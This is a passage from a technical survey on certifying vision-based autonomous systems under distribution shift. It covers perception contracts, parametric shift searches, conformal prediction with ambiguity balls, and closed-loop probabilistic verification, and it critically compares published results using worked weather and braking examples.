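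A perception contract specifies, for each true state, a ball of estimates that the system may return. If the system always respects the contract, and the aircraft stays inside its approach corridor for any estimates that the contract allows, then the landing is safe. The search for a contract starts with a wide range of conditions:

1. Sample states and light conditions, and record the estimates. Fit the centre of the ball by regression, and choose its radius so that a desired fraction of the estimates fall inside.
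2. Compute every state that the aircraft could reach if the estimates may lie anywhere in the ball.
3. If all of these states lie inside the corridor, stop. If at some time they all lie outside it, report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the set of starting positions, remove the light conditions with the largest errors, and start again.

The aircraft started about 2.3 km from touchdown. Ambient light ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 (1.0 is normal), and the sun's angle ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. Li, Yang and colleagues wanted the contract to cover at least 90% of estimates, with 99.9% confidence. This requires about 34,500 samples under Hoeffding's inequality with an allowance of one percentage point, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the method found a set of conditions in which the computed states stayed inside the corridor, with a contract that covered 92.4% of the samples.

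The resulting set has an irregular shape. Perception was often poor when ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It was also poor at near-normal light levels, between 0.95 and 1.1, when the sun angle was between 0.25 and 0.4, because glare hid the points on the runway. At the same sun angles, it worked well with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the darkness. An engineer who assumed that errors grow steadily with distance from normal light would have approved the region with glare.

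| Simulated flights | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, inside the approved light conditions | 30 | 0 |
| Landing, outside them | 10 | 8 |
| Drone race, inside the approved conditions | 20 | 0 |
| Drone race, outside them | 20 | 19 |

(In the drone study, fog and ambient light varied and the contract had to cover only 70% of estimates, because perception was very sensitive to both.)

The proof of safety assumes that perception always respects the contract, but the statistical evidence supports this for only 90% of estimates. One of the 30 safe landings left the computed set of states. The simulations are separate evidence of safety, but 30 runs without a safety violation give a 95% upper limit of 9.5% on the violation rate. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to a contract fixed before sampling, and this one was fitted to the same samples. The effect is probably small because there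 are so many samples.

The 90% is an average over the sampled mix of states and light, so coverage can fall below 90% in some light conditions. Li, Yang and colleagues accept that the guarantee is meaningful only if the sampling distribution stays the same in use. The mix did change in their simulated landings, but the change was favourable, and the contract covered 98.6% of estimates.

### Searching for a bad shift in recorded attributes

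A parametric family can also leave the images alone and describe how the frequencies of recorded attributes change. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, do this for distributions in an exponential family, which have the form

P(W|Z) = g(W) exp( η(Z) T(W) − h(η(Z)) ).

Here W is the attribute whose distribution changes, Z contains the variables that influence it, T(W) is a summary of W, and h makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every distribution of a yes/no attribute has this form, with η as the log-odds and h(η) = ln(1 + e^η). A shift replaces η(Z) by η(Z) + s(Z; δ), where the user chooses the function s and δ contains its parameters. All other conditional distributions stay fixed. The density ratio is then

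w = exp( s T(W) + h(η) − h(η + s) ),

and for several attributes the ratios multiply.

In the running weather example, 10% of images are foggy, so the odds of fog are 1/9. Adding δ = 0.811 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.25 and raises the share of foggy images to 20%. The formula gives a weight of 2 to foggy images and 0.889 to the others. If clear day and dusk keep their relative shares, the failure rate rises from 2.5% to 3.6%.

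Finding the worst δ is harder. With many parameters, the reweighted failure rate can have several local maxima, and large weights make its estimate unreliable. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss ℓ near δ = 0 by a quadratic function. For a constant shift in one attribute, the approximation is

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δ E[cov(ℓ, T | Z)] + ½ δ² E[cov(ℓ, (T − E[T|Z])² | Z)].

All of these terms are averages under the source, so no density ratios are needed. Standard algorithms can find the maximum over all shifts with ‖δ‖ up to a chosen radius, even with many parameters.

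For the fog example, the two coefficients are 0.0095 and 0.0076, and the approximation at δ = 0.811 is 3.5%, close to the true 3.6%. At δ = 5 it gives 16.8%, although the true rate is 11.4% and even permanent fog gives 12%. Thams and colleagues bound the error for a constant shift in one attribute by ½‖δ‖² times the largest change in the second covariance between the source and the shifted distribution. This bound depends on the second covariance away from the source, so it can't be calculated from the values at δ = 0 alone.

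They tested the search on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated images of faces. The shift had 31 parameters, which changed how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred, given other attributes. The following results are averages over 100 validation sets, with a radius of 2:

| Search method | Accuracy before shift | Accuracy after shift | Estimated accuracy after shift | Search time |
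|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 0.912 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.01 s |
| Direct reweighting | 0.912 | 0.889 | 0.821 | 2.14 s |

The quadratic approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of cases. A typical shift raised the probability that an older woman is bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, among other changes, and reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. With a radius of 8, accuracy dropped by 23% on average.

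This method searches for a bad shift and does not certify a bound. A shift that reduces accuracy to 0.874 proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a worse shift may exist within the same radius. For a safety argument, the search can expose a weakness before an engineer starts work on a certificate, but finding no weakness does not prove that none exists.

Their laboratory-testing example shows why shifts defined by parameters can be more realistic than shifts defined by subpopulations. A model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a test, which happens for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Subbaswamy and Adams's conditional version of the worst-subpopulation method keeps the share of sick patients fixed and selects the worst fraction within each group. If that fraction is 20%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick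 ones, because 27% of healthy patients are tested and 27% of sick patients are not.

The user can change testing rates for all patients together by shifting the log-odds. A shift of +2 raises the rates to 95% for sick patients and 73% for healthy ones, and a shift of −2 lowers them to 27% and 5%. Sick patients remain more likely to be tested either way. An additional parameter, with its own limit, can let the log-odds for the two groups shift by different amounts.

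### How well does modelled weather match real weather?

The guarantees above cover modelled conditions, and they apply to real ones only as far as the models are accurate. Wu and colleagues trained their generators on images to which a program had added fog or blur, so their proofs apply to a learned imitation of these synthetic effects. The landing study uses a spotlight in a simulator to represent the sun, and the drone flew through a computer reconstruction of the laboratory.

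For learned changes, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a well-trained generator can, with high probability, use some z of limited size to produce an image within a small distance β of the real changed image. The real image may still lie outside S(x), so to cover it, the proof would have to include a ball of radius β around each generated image. Wu and colleagues also warn that the theorem's conditions may fail in practice, and they want people to inspect the generated images.

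A more direct check uses pairs of photographs of the same scene, one taken in clear air and one in real fog of measured density. The engineer adds simulated fog of that density to the clear photograph and runs the detector on both foggy versions. A safety argument requires the detector to fail at the same rate on simulated and real fog, whether or not the images look alike.

Suppose, in another invented example, that among 400 such pairs the detector fails on both versions of 18 scenes, only on the real fog in 30, and only on the rendered fog in 18. It then fails on 12% of the real images and 9% of the rendered ones. The usual normal approximation for paired data puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the difference at 3 + 1.645 × 1.73 = 5.8 points. The engineer would have to add 5.8 points to any bound from rendered fog at that density, and split the permitted error probability between the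 two estimates.

Such pairs are hard to collect, as Wu and colleagues note about photographing a street at different times of day. The correction also applies only to densities and places like those in the photographs. If the real photographs only cover densities up to 0.7, the bounds for densities between 0.7 and 1 depend on the renderer alone.

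## How much tighter are structured guarantees in published comparisons?

In the invented weather example, the generic ball had the advantage of a radius equal to the exact distance to the target, which no engineer would know. A few studies compare structured and generic models on the same problem, and much of the gain they report depends on the size chosen for the generic ball.

### Reweighting the inputs and keeping a small ball

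Ai and Ren reweight the source data for the change in P(X) and let P(Y|X) vary within an f-divergence ball of radius ρ at every input. A small ball like this, placed only on the factor that a structured model would hold fixed, here P(Y|X), is a residual ball. Their method reduces to weighted conformal prediction when ρ = 0, and to the generic method of Cauchois and colleagues when the weights are equal.

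For 90% coverage and a KL ball, the procedure is:

1. Find the miss rate m below 10% that satisfies 0.1 ln(0.1/m) + 0.9 ln(0.9/(1 − m)) = ρ. No shift inside the ball can raise a miss rate of m above 10%. For ρ = 0.01, m is 6.3%.
2. Estimate the density ratio of the inputs from unlabelled target data.
3. Run weighted conformal prediction with a desired coverage of 1 − m, here 93.7%.

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees 93.7% coverage only on average over inputs, while the ball applies at each input separately. The proof uses Jensen's inequality to combine the two. The lowest coverage the ball allows at an input is a convex function of the coverage there before the shift, so its average over inputs is at least the function's value at 93.7%, which is 90%.

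At these settings, errors in the estimated weights reduce coverage by at most 1.25 percentage points for each percentage point of total variation distance between the true target input distribution and the one the weights imply. Ai and Ren also give a debiased version, which estimates how the scores depend on the input. Apart from sampling error, its coverage loss depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in this second estimate, so the loss is small if either estimate is good.

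In the weather example, a residual ball of radius 0.01 raises the reweighted failure rate from 3.8% to 6.8%. A single KL ball large enough to cover both changes has a radius of 0.092 + 0.01 and gives a failure rate of 12.2%.

### A simulation with a known answer

Ai and Ren's simulation has 50 independent standard normal inputs. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten of them plus standard normal noise. In the target distribution, the mean of one input rises by η and that of another falls by η. The noise density is also multiplied by 0.96 within 1.86 of zero and by 1.59 further out, which amounts to a conditional KL radius of 0.01. Each of the 100 runs uses 2,000 source cases, half of them for calibration, and 2,000 target cases.

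To set the generic radius, they use the chain rule for the KL divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_X‖P_X) + the average over target inputs of KL(Q_{Y|X}‖P_{Y|X}).

The generic ball therefore gets a radius of ρ plus the estimated divergence between the input distributions.

Plain and weighted conformal intervals both fell short of 90% coverage. The generic ball's intervals were overly conservative and often infinite. The combined method covered almost exactly 90% at ρ = 0.01 and stayed reasonably close for larger ρ. Ai and Ren plot average lengths with every infinite interval replaced by 17, so a ratio of average lengths would mostly reflect the choice of 17.

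The design is simple enough to calculate what to expect, if we assume that the regression finds the true weights and that the input divergence, which equals η², is known exactly:

| η | Generic radius | Source coverage the ball requires | Generic interval length | Combined interval length | Effective calibration cases (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 94.9% | 3.9 | 3.7 | 980 |
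| 0.5 | 0.26 | 99.7% | 5.9 | 3.7 | 607 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 99.994% | Infinite | 3.7 | 278 |

For the small shift, the generic interval is only about 5% longer. For the largest shift, the generic method would need about 17,000 calibration cases to support 99.994% coverage, and there are only 1,000. A larger shift also affects the combined method, by reducing its effective sample size, which makes its threshold noisier.

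This design favours the combined method because the change in the noise is the worst one that a KL ball of radius 0.01 allows. In the source, 93.7% of the noise lies within 1.86 of zero, and the shift reduces this to exactly 90%. The near-perfect coverage at ρ = 0.01 therefore follows from the choice of shift, and a milder change with the same divergence would have produced some overcoverage.

The input shift also has almost no effect on coverage. The noise doesn't depend on the inputs, so an accurate regression makes errors of the same size before and after the inputs change. By the same calculation, plain and weighted intervals both cover about 86%, and the whole shortfall comes from the noise. The generic ball still uses up to 0.64 of its radius to allow for the input shift.

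### Three data sets

The other comparisons in the paper use a desired coverage of 80% and 100 random splits each.

| Task | Source | Target | Origin of the conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of a school programme for students who did not take part | 3,384 participants | 7,007 non-participants | Two of ten variables removed, outcomes partly simulated |
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | 103,021 people in New York | 4,899 people in South Dakota | Real |
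| Willingness to share a COVID headline | 811 people in the original study | 1,583 people in a replication | Real |

In all three cases, plain and weighted conformal prediction covered less than 80%, the generic ball covered much more than 80%, and the combined method came close to 80% for a wide range of ρ. On the income and COVID data, weighting alone helped somewhat but not enough, so either P(Y|X) also changed or the estimated weights were poor.

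These results are more persuasive than the simulation because nobody designed the income and COVID shifts to suit a method. But the wide range of ρ is less impressive than it sounds. On those two data sets ρ ran from 0.005 to 0.04, which corresponds to required source coverage of about 84% to 90%, so the combined method could hardly have ended up far above 80%. An engineer without labelled target data also can't tell from the curves which ρ to use. Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper bound from a small labelled target sample, or reporting results for a series of values.

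The COVID data also produced infinite intervals. With about 405 calibration cases, a KL ball gives an infinite interval once its radius exceeds about 0.70. Since ρ never exceeded 0.04, a radius that large would have to come almost entirely from the estimated input shift.

### A decision that gets easier as the shift grows

Cai and colleagues compare the two approaches by calculation on a problem in which a decision-maker chooses x between −1 and 1 and pays c times x. The cost c is an observed number z plus noise, and the aim is to minimise a high quantile of the payment, such as the 80th percentile. The best choice is −1 if c is reliably positive and 1 if it is reliably negative. When the sign is too uncertain, the cautious choice is 0, so a method's probability of choosing 0 measures how conservative it is.

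In the source, z has mean 0. In the target its mean is s, while the distribution of c given z is unchanged. The structured method uses that fact. The generic method allows any normal distribution of (c, z) with the same covariance whose mean lies within R of the source mean, and R must be at least √2 s to include the target. Here are the probabilities of choosing 0 when z and the noise both have standard deviation 1:

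| s | Structured | Generic, published formula | Generic, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 89% | 97% |
| 2 | 12% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 2% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The last column corrects what appears to be a slip in the published formula, and the correction makes the generic set look worse. The formula lets the average of c at a given z move by R. But the generic set allows the mean of c to rise while the mean of z falls, and together these shifts can move that average by up to √2 R, or 2s.

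This set contains only normal distributions of one shape, so it is smaller than a Wasserstein ball of radius R. The ball includes every distribution in the set, because shifting a distribution by a fixed amount puts it exactly that Wasserstein distance from the original. A guarantee over the ball is therefore at least as cautious.

The numbers in the structured column fall because of the direction of the shift. For every s, the structured rule chooses 0 when z is within 0.84 of zero, and z is near zero less often as s grows. If the target had more values of z near zero, the structured method would choose 0 more often than before. The generic column rises for a more general reason. The set has to grow with the shift, so it includes more distributions in which c and z are related differently.

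Cai and colleagues also ran experiments, but without a generic baseline, because they consider existing methods inapplicable without major changes. They moved the mean of every input from 0 to 1 and measured coverage, which is how often a set of possible costs contained the true one. The target was 80%. With two inputs, coverage was 78% with or without weights from a classifier. With four inputs, the weights raised it from 55% to 81%, and with eight, from 42% to 83%.

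In the two-input case, the KL divergence between the input distributions is 1, so a KL ball would require 99.94% source coverage. That takes about 1,800 calibration cases, but the experiment used 1,000, so the generic guarantee would have been useless. The same shift lowered the unweighted method's coverage by only two points.

### Sets with independence built in

Other work restricts the ambiguity set by assuming that some quantities are independent. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) considers N independent draws from one unknown distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ. A generic ball around the joint distribution of the draws needs a radius of Nρ to contain all the possible joint distributions of these draws, and it also contains joint distributions with dependent draws.

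The paper's simplest example has two draws, both with a nominal value of 0, and a loss of half the squared difference between them. The transport cost is the squared distance that probability moves. In the structured set, the worst distribution puts half its probability at √ρ and half at −√ρ. Two independent draws differ half the time, so the average loss is ρ. The generic ball also allows a distribution that always places one draw at √ρ and the other at −√ρ, which gives an average loss of 2ρ.

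The relative gain can also be unlimited. If the nominal distribution puts equal probability on 1 and −1 and the loss is minus the product of two draws, the structured worst case is 0 at every radius, because the expected product under the structured model is the square of the mean. The generic worst case is at least ρ.

Assuming independence can also make the detector's guarantee much tighter. Suppose the detector fails on 2.5% of images and the distribution of images may shift by a total variation distance of 0.1. Its worst failure rate is then 12.5%, so it fails on both of two independent images with probability at most 1.6%. A generic ball of radius 0.2 on pairs of images gives a bound of about 20%. But independence is a poor assumption for consecutive frames of the same pedestrian. Whatever hides the pedestrian in one frame usually hides them in the next, so the 1.6% bound would be far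 too low.

The structured worst case is hard to compute because a mixture of two product distributions is generally not a product distribution. Kharitenko and colleagues approximate it from above, using sets of M draws whose joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. In the product example with ρ = 1, this bound is at most 4/(M − 1), or 0.1 with 41 draws. For concave losses that don't grow too fast, the bounds converge to the structured value as M increases. In another example, the structured value is finite but every bound is infinite. The computation grows quickly with M and is practical only for a few draws and a nominal distribution with few possible values.

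Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use independence between components of a single random vector, such as disturbances acting on different robots. They build one Wasserstein ball per component and combine the balls into a set of product distributions. They compare this set with a generic ball built from the same samples, with the same confidence of containing the true distribution. The generic radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the total dimension. The rate for the structured set has the dimension of the largest component in place of d. With three components of three dimensions each, halving the radius takes 512 times as much data for the generic ball and 8 times as much for the structured set.

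The constants also matter. If every variable ranges from 0 to 1, the paper's formula with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence gives the generic ball a radius of about 69. No two distributions on that range are more than 3 apart, so the ball excludes none of them, and it would need over 10¹⁶ samples before it excluded any. Each component ball has a radius of 0.85, compared with a maximum possible distance of 1.73, so the structured set is only slightly informative.

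This gain concerns sampling error within one distribution, and neither set accounts for a shift between testing and use. The gain also depends on requiring the ball to contain the whole true distribution. Chaouach and colleagues cite work that avoids the dependence on dimension by sizing the ball for one decision problem. For a single failure rate, the exact binomial limit already avoids it, since the limit is the same whether the input is one number or a million pixels.

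### The same experiment under different matching rules

In Ai and Ren's medium shift, with η = 0.5, the result can change substantially with the choice of radius. The combined interval has a length of 3.7 throughout.

| How the generic radius is chosen | Radius | Generic interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to 90% coverage on labelled target data | 0.01 | 3.7 |
| True input divergence plus 0.01 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
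| Twice the true input divergence plus 0.01 | 0.51 | Infinite |

The generic method does as well as the structured one when labelled target data are available, because the input shift is harmless and an ambiguity ball of radius 0.01 is enough. But the generic method gives no usable answer if a modest safety margin is added to the input divergence.

The chain rule in the middle row gives the smallest ball guaranteed to contain every target the combined method covers. It is therefore a reasonable way to compare two guarantees, and it favours the ball in one respect because it includes no safety margin. But it requires an estimate of the density ratio, and an engineer who has that estimate would have little reason to reduce it to a single number. Without unlabelled target data, neither the combined method nor this radius is available, and the comparison is little help in choosing a model.

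Cai and colleagues use a radius that just reaches the target, which requires knowing s. In a numerical test, Kharitenko and colleagues set the radius to 0.2 when the true distance was about 0.19. They note that in practice the distance is unknown and people usually tune the radius by cross-validation. However, cross-validation on source data gives no information about a later shift.

The assumed structure holds by construction in Ai and Ren's simulation, in the examples of Cai and colleagues and in the two independence models. Only the income and COVID comparisons involve naturally occurring shifts, and both use tabular personal data. The closest evidence for perception comes from Park and colleagues' DomainNet tests. There, the method that used only the largest density ratio amounted to a generic ball, and it needed larger prediction sets than the method that estimated the ratio. But those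 tests used benchmark images, and none of these comparisons used data from a deployed perception system.

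## How do shift models enter a closed-loop guarantee?

The guarantees so far cover only the component. But missing a pedestrian in one camera frame does no harm if the detector finds them in the next frame and the car still has room to stop. A safety argument needs a bound on the probability of a collision over a whole drive. That probability depends on how errors in successive frames are related and on how the car responds to them.

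### The loop and the contract

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe the loop with four equations:

- Sensing: o_t = g(s_t, e_t). The camera turns the true state s_t, such as the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and the surroundings e_t, such as fog, into an image.
- Perception: ŝ_t = h(o_t). A neural network estimates the state from the image.
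- Control: u_t = π(ŝ_t). The controller chooses an action, such as braking.
- Dynamics: s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t). The action changes the state, and the cycle repeats.

Engineers usually know π and f and can analyse them with standard tools. They have no usable equations for the first two steps, so they replace those steps with a statistical claim. An assume-guarantee contract connects this claim to the analysis of π and f by setting a limit on perception errors. Engineers verify the rest of the system assuming the detector stays within that limit, and separately collect evidence that it does. The aircraft-landing study used such a contract, with a ball of permitted estimates instead of an error rate.

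Shift models supply the limit on the detector's error rate that a closed-loop guarantee uses. In the running weather example, suppose the car hits a pedestrian only if the detector misses them in three consecutive frames. The 4,000 labelled images give an upper limit of about 16% on the miss rate in fog. If errors in fog are independent, the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian in all three of a given set of fog frames is at most 0.16³, or 0.41%.

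### The controller changes the inputs

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 20% of frames taken from beyond 30 m and in 2% of nearer ones. Test drives at constant speed produce equal numbers of each, so the average miss rate is 11%. A new controller then slows the car early, and 80% of the frames now come from beyond 30 m. The average miss rate rises to 16.4%, although neither the detector nor the road has changed. The controller has caused a covariate shift, with distance as the input.

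A contract that limits the average miss rate to 11% no longer holds, but one that states 20% and 2% for the two distances still holds, because it makes no claim about how often the car is at each distance. The contract with separate rates is also more useful for verification, because engineers who know only the average have to allow for most of the misses happening just before impact.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu et al., 2025) builds such a contract for emergency braking. A car approaching a stationary obstacle must stay more than 5 m away from it. The car brakes only when the detector reports the obstacle, either lightly or fully depending on its speed and distance.

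Their model is an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov chain gives one probability for each move from one state to the next. A Markov decision process adds choices that the model leaves open, such as where exactly the car is within a range of distances. The interval version also replaces each probability by a range. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of a collision over all the open choices and all the values in the ranges. The construction has four steps:

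1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, and count the detections in each.
2. Compute an exact Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, dividing the permitted error probability among the bins.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the whole data set, and widen each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the bin.
4. Combine these intervals with the equations for braking and motion, and run the model checker.

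Step 3 is needed because the interval from step 2 covers only the average detection probability in the bin. If the controller keeps the car near the far end of a bin, the real probability there is lower than the average, so the controller still causes covariate shift within the bin. In a synthetic test, Cleaveland and colleagues set the detection probability at x metres to 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). Across a 5 m bin centred on 35 m, this probability falls from 56% to 44%, so step 3 widens the interval by 12 percentage points at each end. A 1 m bin would add only 2.5 points, but it would contain a fifth as much data, so its confidence interval would be wider.

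They also tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. The perception data came from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m. To see whether the model predicted the collision probability, they ran the braking controller 500 times from 50 m at 20 m/s, and 330 runs ended in a crash. From these runs they calculated a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70%. The model's predicted range contained this whole interval for every bin width they tried. A model that used the observed detection rates without intervals never contained it, and leaving out step 3 worked only with small bins.

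The contract thus held despite a large change in the distances and speeds at which the car used its detector. But it describes detection by distance alone, so it would fail if speed also affected detection, for example through motion blur. The 181,000 frames come from only 500 approaches, with about nine frames per approach in each 5 m bin. If neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together, intervals that treat them as independent are too narrow. The guarantee also assumes that the widening in step 3 is large enough, and the study doesn't test a new environment.

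### Limiting the shift that a new controller causes

In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis*, Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) calculate how far a new controller can shift the distribution of trajectories, and account for that shift when designing the controller. The controller measures the state exactly, so their systems have no perception component. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus a random disturbance. The designer has an approximate model of the system and N trajectories recorded under an old controller.

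The controller affects the distribution of states but not the distribution of disturbances, such as gusts of wind. The designer can therefore use the model to work out the disturbances in the recorded data and predict the trajectories they would produce under a new controller. System level synthesis makes this convenient because the designer directly chooses the map from disturbances to trajectories instead of choosing the control gains.

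Micheli and colleagues put a Wasserstein ball around the predicted trajectories. Its radius depends on the controller:

radius = (γD + κG) / (1 − γ).

D is the average distance between the predicted trajectories and the recorded ones. G measures how strongly states and controls respond to disturbances. γ must be below 1 and at least as large as the model error times G. κ bounds the distance between the recorded disturbances and their true distribution. If the model is exact, γ can be zero, which removes the term with D. Even if the model is wrong, D is small when the new controller behaves much like the old one, so changing the controller gradually causes a smaller unpredictable shift than replacing it.

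A numerical test used 20 recorded ten-step trajectories and a two-dimensional state. The constraint required the first coordinate's average over the worst 30% of outcomes to stay below a limit. The test drew 50 random model errors and ran each resulting controller on 100 new trajectories. The robust controllers always satisfied the constraint, while controllers designed without an ambiguity ball consistently violated it.

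However, Micheli and colleagues set κ to 0.005 by hand in these tests. The κ that their theorem guarantees shrinks only as N^(−1/(nT)), where N is the number of trajectories, n is the state dimension, and T is the number of steps. Here nT is 20, so halving the guaranteed κ takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many trajectories.

### Density ratios over a whole trajectory

Balls based on density ratios also work poorly for long trajectories, because the ratio for a sequence is the product of the ratios for its steps. If each step can be up to 1.1 times as likely in the target as in the source, a sequence of 50 steps can be up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely.

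Suppose the probability of an accident at each step is 0.02%, whatever happened before. Over 50 steps this comes to 1.0%. A ball that contains every distribution of trajectories with a density ratio up to 117 gives a bound of 100%. If the ratio is instead limited to 1.1 at each step, which compounds to about 117 over 50 steps, the probability per step rises to at most 0.022% and the total to 1.1%. The ball's bound is much looser because, as with single images, its adversary can concentrate the entire change on the failures.

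Using KL divergence doesn't help. If the weather in the running example changed independently at every step, the divergence between source and target would be 0.092 per step, or 4.6 over 50 steps. For a source accident rate of 1%, a KL ball of that radius gives an upper bound above 99.9% on the target accident rate.

If the same weather lasts for the whole drive, the engineer needs to reweight only the choice of context, so the ratio for a foggy drive is 2 whether the drive has 50 steps or 5,000. A per-context contract can bound R_c, the probability of a collision on a drive in context c. The collision rate in the target is then Σ q_c R_c, where q_c is the share of target drives in context c. This is the weighted average used for single images, applied to whole drives.

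### Weather that lasts

Persistence also changes the collision probability itself. In the target mix of 50% clear day, 30% dusk and 20% fog, the average miss rate is 3.8%. If each frame had its own independent weather, three given consecutive frames would all be misses with probability 0.038³, or 0.55 in 10,000. If the weather stays the same and errors are independent within it, the probability is

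0.5 × 0.01³ + 0.3 × 0.03³ + 0.2 × 0.12³ = 3.5 in 10,000.

Nearly all of this comes from fog. Other causes of misses, such as a parked van, also tend to last from one frame to the next. At the extreme, the detector misses a pedestrian either in all three frames or in none:

| What stays the same over three frames | Probability of three misses, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 |
| The weather | 3.5 |
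| The weather and everything else that causes a miss | 380 |

All three rows have the same miss rate in every context, so even a per-context contract can't distinguish the last two. To exclude the last row, the contract must limit the probability of a miss given the context and everything that happened in earlier frames. Supporting such a claim requires test sequences, because separate images contain no information about how errors cluster.

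Persistent weather lowers the risk of an accident when a single miss is enough to cause one. The probability of at least one miss in 50 frames is 86% if the weather changes independently at every frame and 63% if it stays the same, because many of the misses then fall on the same foggy drives. This clustering raises the risk when an accident takes several misses in a row.

### Any sequence of light conditions

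*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) builds persistence into the model. Its main system is an aircraft that follows the centreline of a taxiway using TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera image. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it.

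Watson and colleagues sort the test images into bright and dark, and for each light condition and position they count how often the network, TaxiNet, outputs each estimate. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. The gap can be wider at individual positions. When the aircraft is 1.6 to 4.8 m to one side and pointing straight ahead, the network gets both position and heading right in at most 85% of bright images and 11% of dark ones. In most of the dark errors, it places the aircraft on the centreline with its nose turned.

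A scenario is a period of constant light, here 20 steps. For each scenario, Watson and colleagues compute a vector b, which gives the probability of failure from each starting position, and a matrix A, which gives the probabilities of ending in each position without failing. Two scenarios in a row have the matrix A₁A₂ and the failure vector b₁ + A₁b₂, so the engineer can combine scenarios without analysing the whole sequence again. For a starting distribution x, the failure probability is x·b, and a linear program finds the worst x that meets a given condition. These are the results when the aircraft starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability:

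| Light over two 20-step scenarios | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Light redrawn at every step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to a model built from the pooled images. An equal mix of wholly bright and wholly dark runs would average about 29%, so pooling barely affects the overall risk here. But it hides that the system works fairly well in bright light and fails more than half the time in the dark.

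When the order of the scenarios is unknown, Watson and colleagues use a proof rule. They look for a condition on the starting distribution with two properties:

- Every scenario that starts from a distribution meeting the condition fails with probability at most ε.
- If the scenario doesn't fail, the distribution at its end meets the condition again.

A solver checks both. Any k scenarios in any order then fail with probability at most

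1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For bright light alone, they prove this with ε = 1%, so ten scenarios fail with probability at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε is 30.6%, which raises the bound to 51.8% for two scenarios and 84% for five. The two-scenario bound doesn't cover every starting distribution in the table, since two dark scenarios can fail with probability 55.1%, so some of those distributions must violate the condition.

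The same approach, applied to a simulated racing car, treats left turns, right turns and straights as scenarios. If the car starts well placed, it fails with probability at most 33.8% on four left turns and 6.9% on four right turns. For any order of right turns and straights, the rule gives ε = 13% per segment, or 42.7% over four segments. This bound is higher than the one for four right turns partly because the rule allows a wider range of starting positions. Including left turns raises ε to 74%, which is too high to be useful for more than one or two segments.

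This shift model allows any sequence of known conditions but holds the error probabilities within each condition fixed. Watson and colleagues use the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, without confidence intervals, so their figures are not certified bounds. They also warn readers not to take the high error probabilities literally, because the models are simplified. The shift model does not cover light between bright and dark, or light that changes during a scenario.

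### Checking the model against a new environment

Peper and colleagues also build an interval Markov decision process from test data, but they add a check on whether it still fits after the environment changes:

1. Divide the state space into tiles, collect estimates in each, and compute exact intervals for the probability of each estimate.
2. Use the controller and the equations of motion to list the tiles that could follow each combination of tile and estimate.
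3. Run a model checker to find the lowest probability of success, 1 − β.
4. Collect data in the new environment. For each tile, apply Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior, to find how plausible each set of error probabilities is.
5. Compute how much of this plausibility lies inside the intervals from step 1. The result, 1 − γ, is the conformance confidence.

With confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals in step 1 make it easier for a new environment to fit within them, but they lower the guaranteed success probability.

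Peper and colleagues first tested this on a simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint whose position it can estimate only with noise. The agent had to come within 2 units of the waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. They used 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. The guaranteed success probability was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point near the waypoint.

The shift was created by adding a constant bias to the estimates, and 1,000 trajectories were recorded in each environment. In this experiment, the model checker gave a success probability between 58% and 100%.

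| Environment | Observed success rate | Median conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No shift (four data sets) | 100% | 65–78% |
| Bias of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| Bias of 2.70 | 17.6% | 0% |
| Bias of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The check separated the four unshifted data sets from all ten shifted ones, including seven not shown here. But these were easy cases. Peper and colleagues left out every bias between 0 and 2.45 because they could not classify those environments, where the observed success rate didn't clearly contradict the model. An engineer would most need the check in such environments, where performance has dropped but the system hasn't obviously failed.

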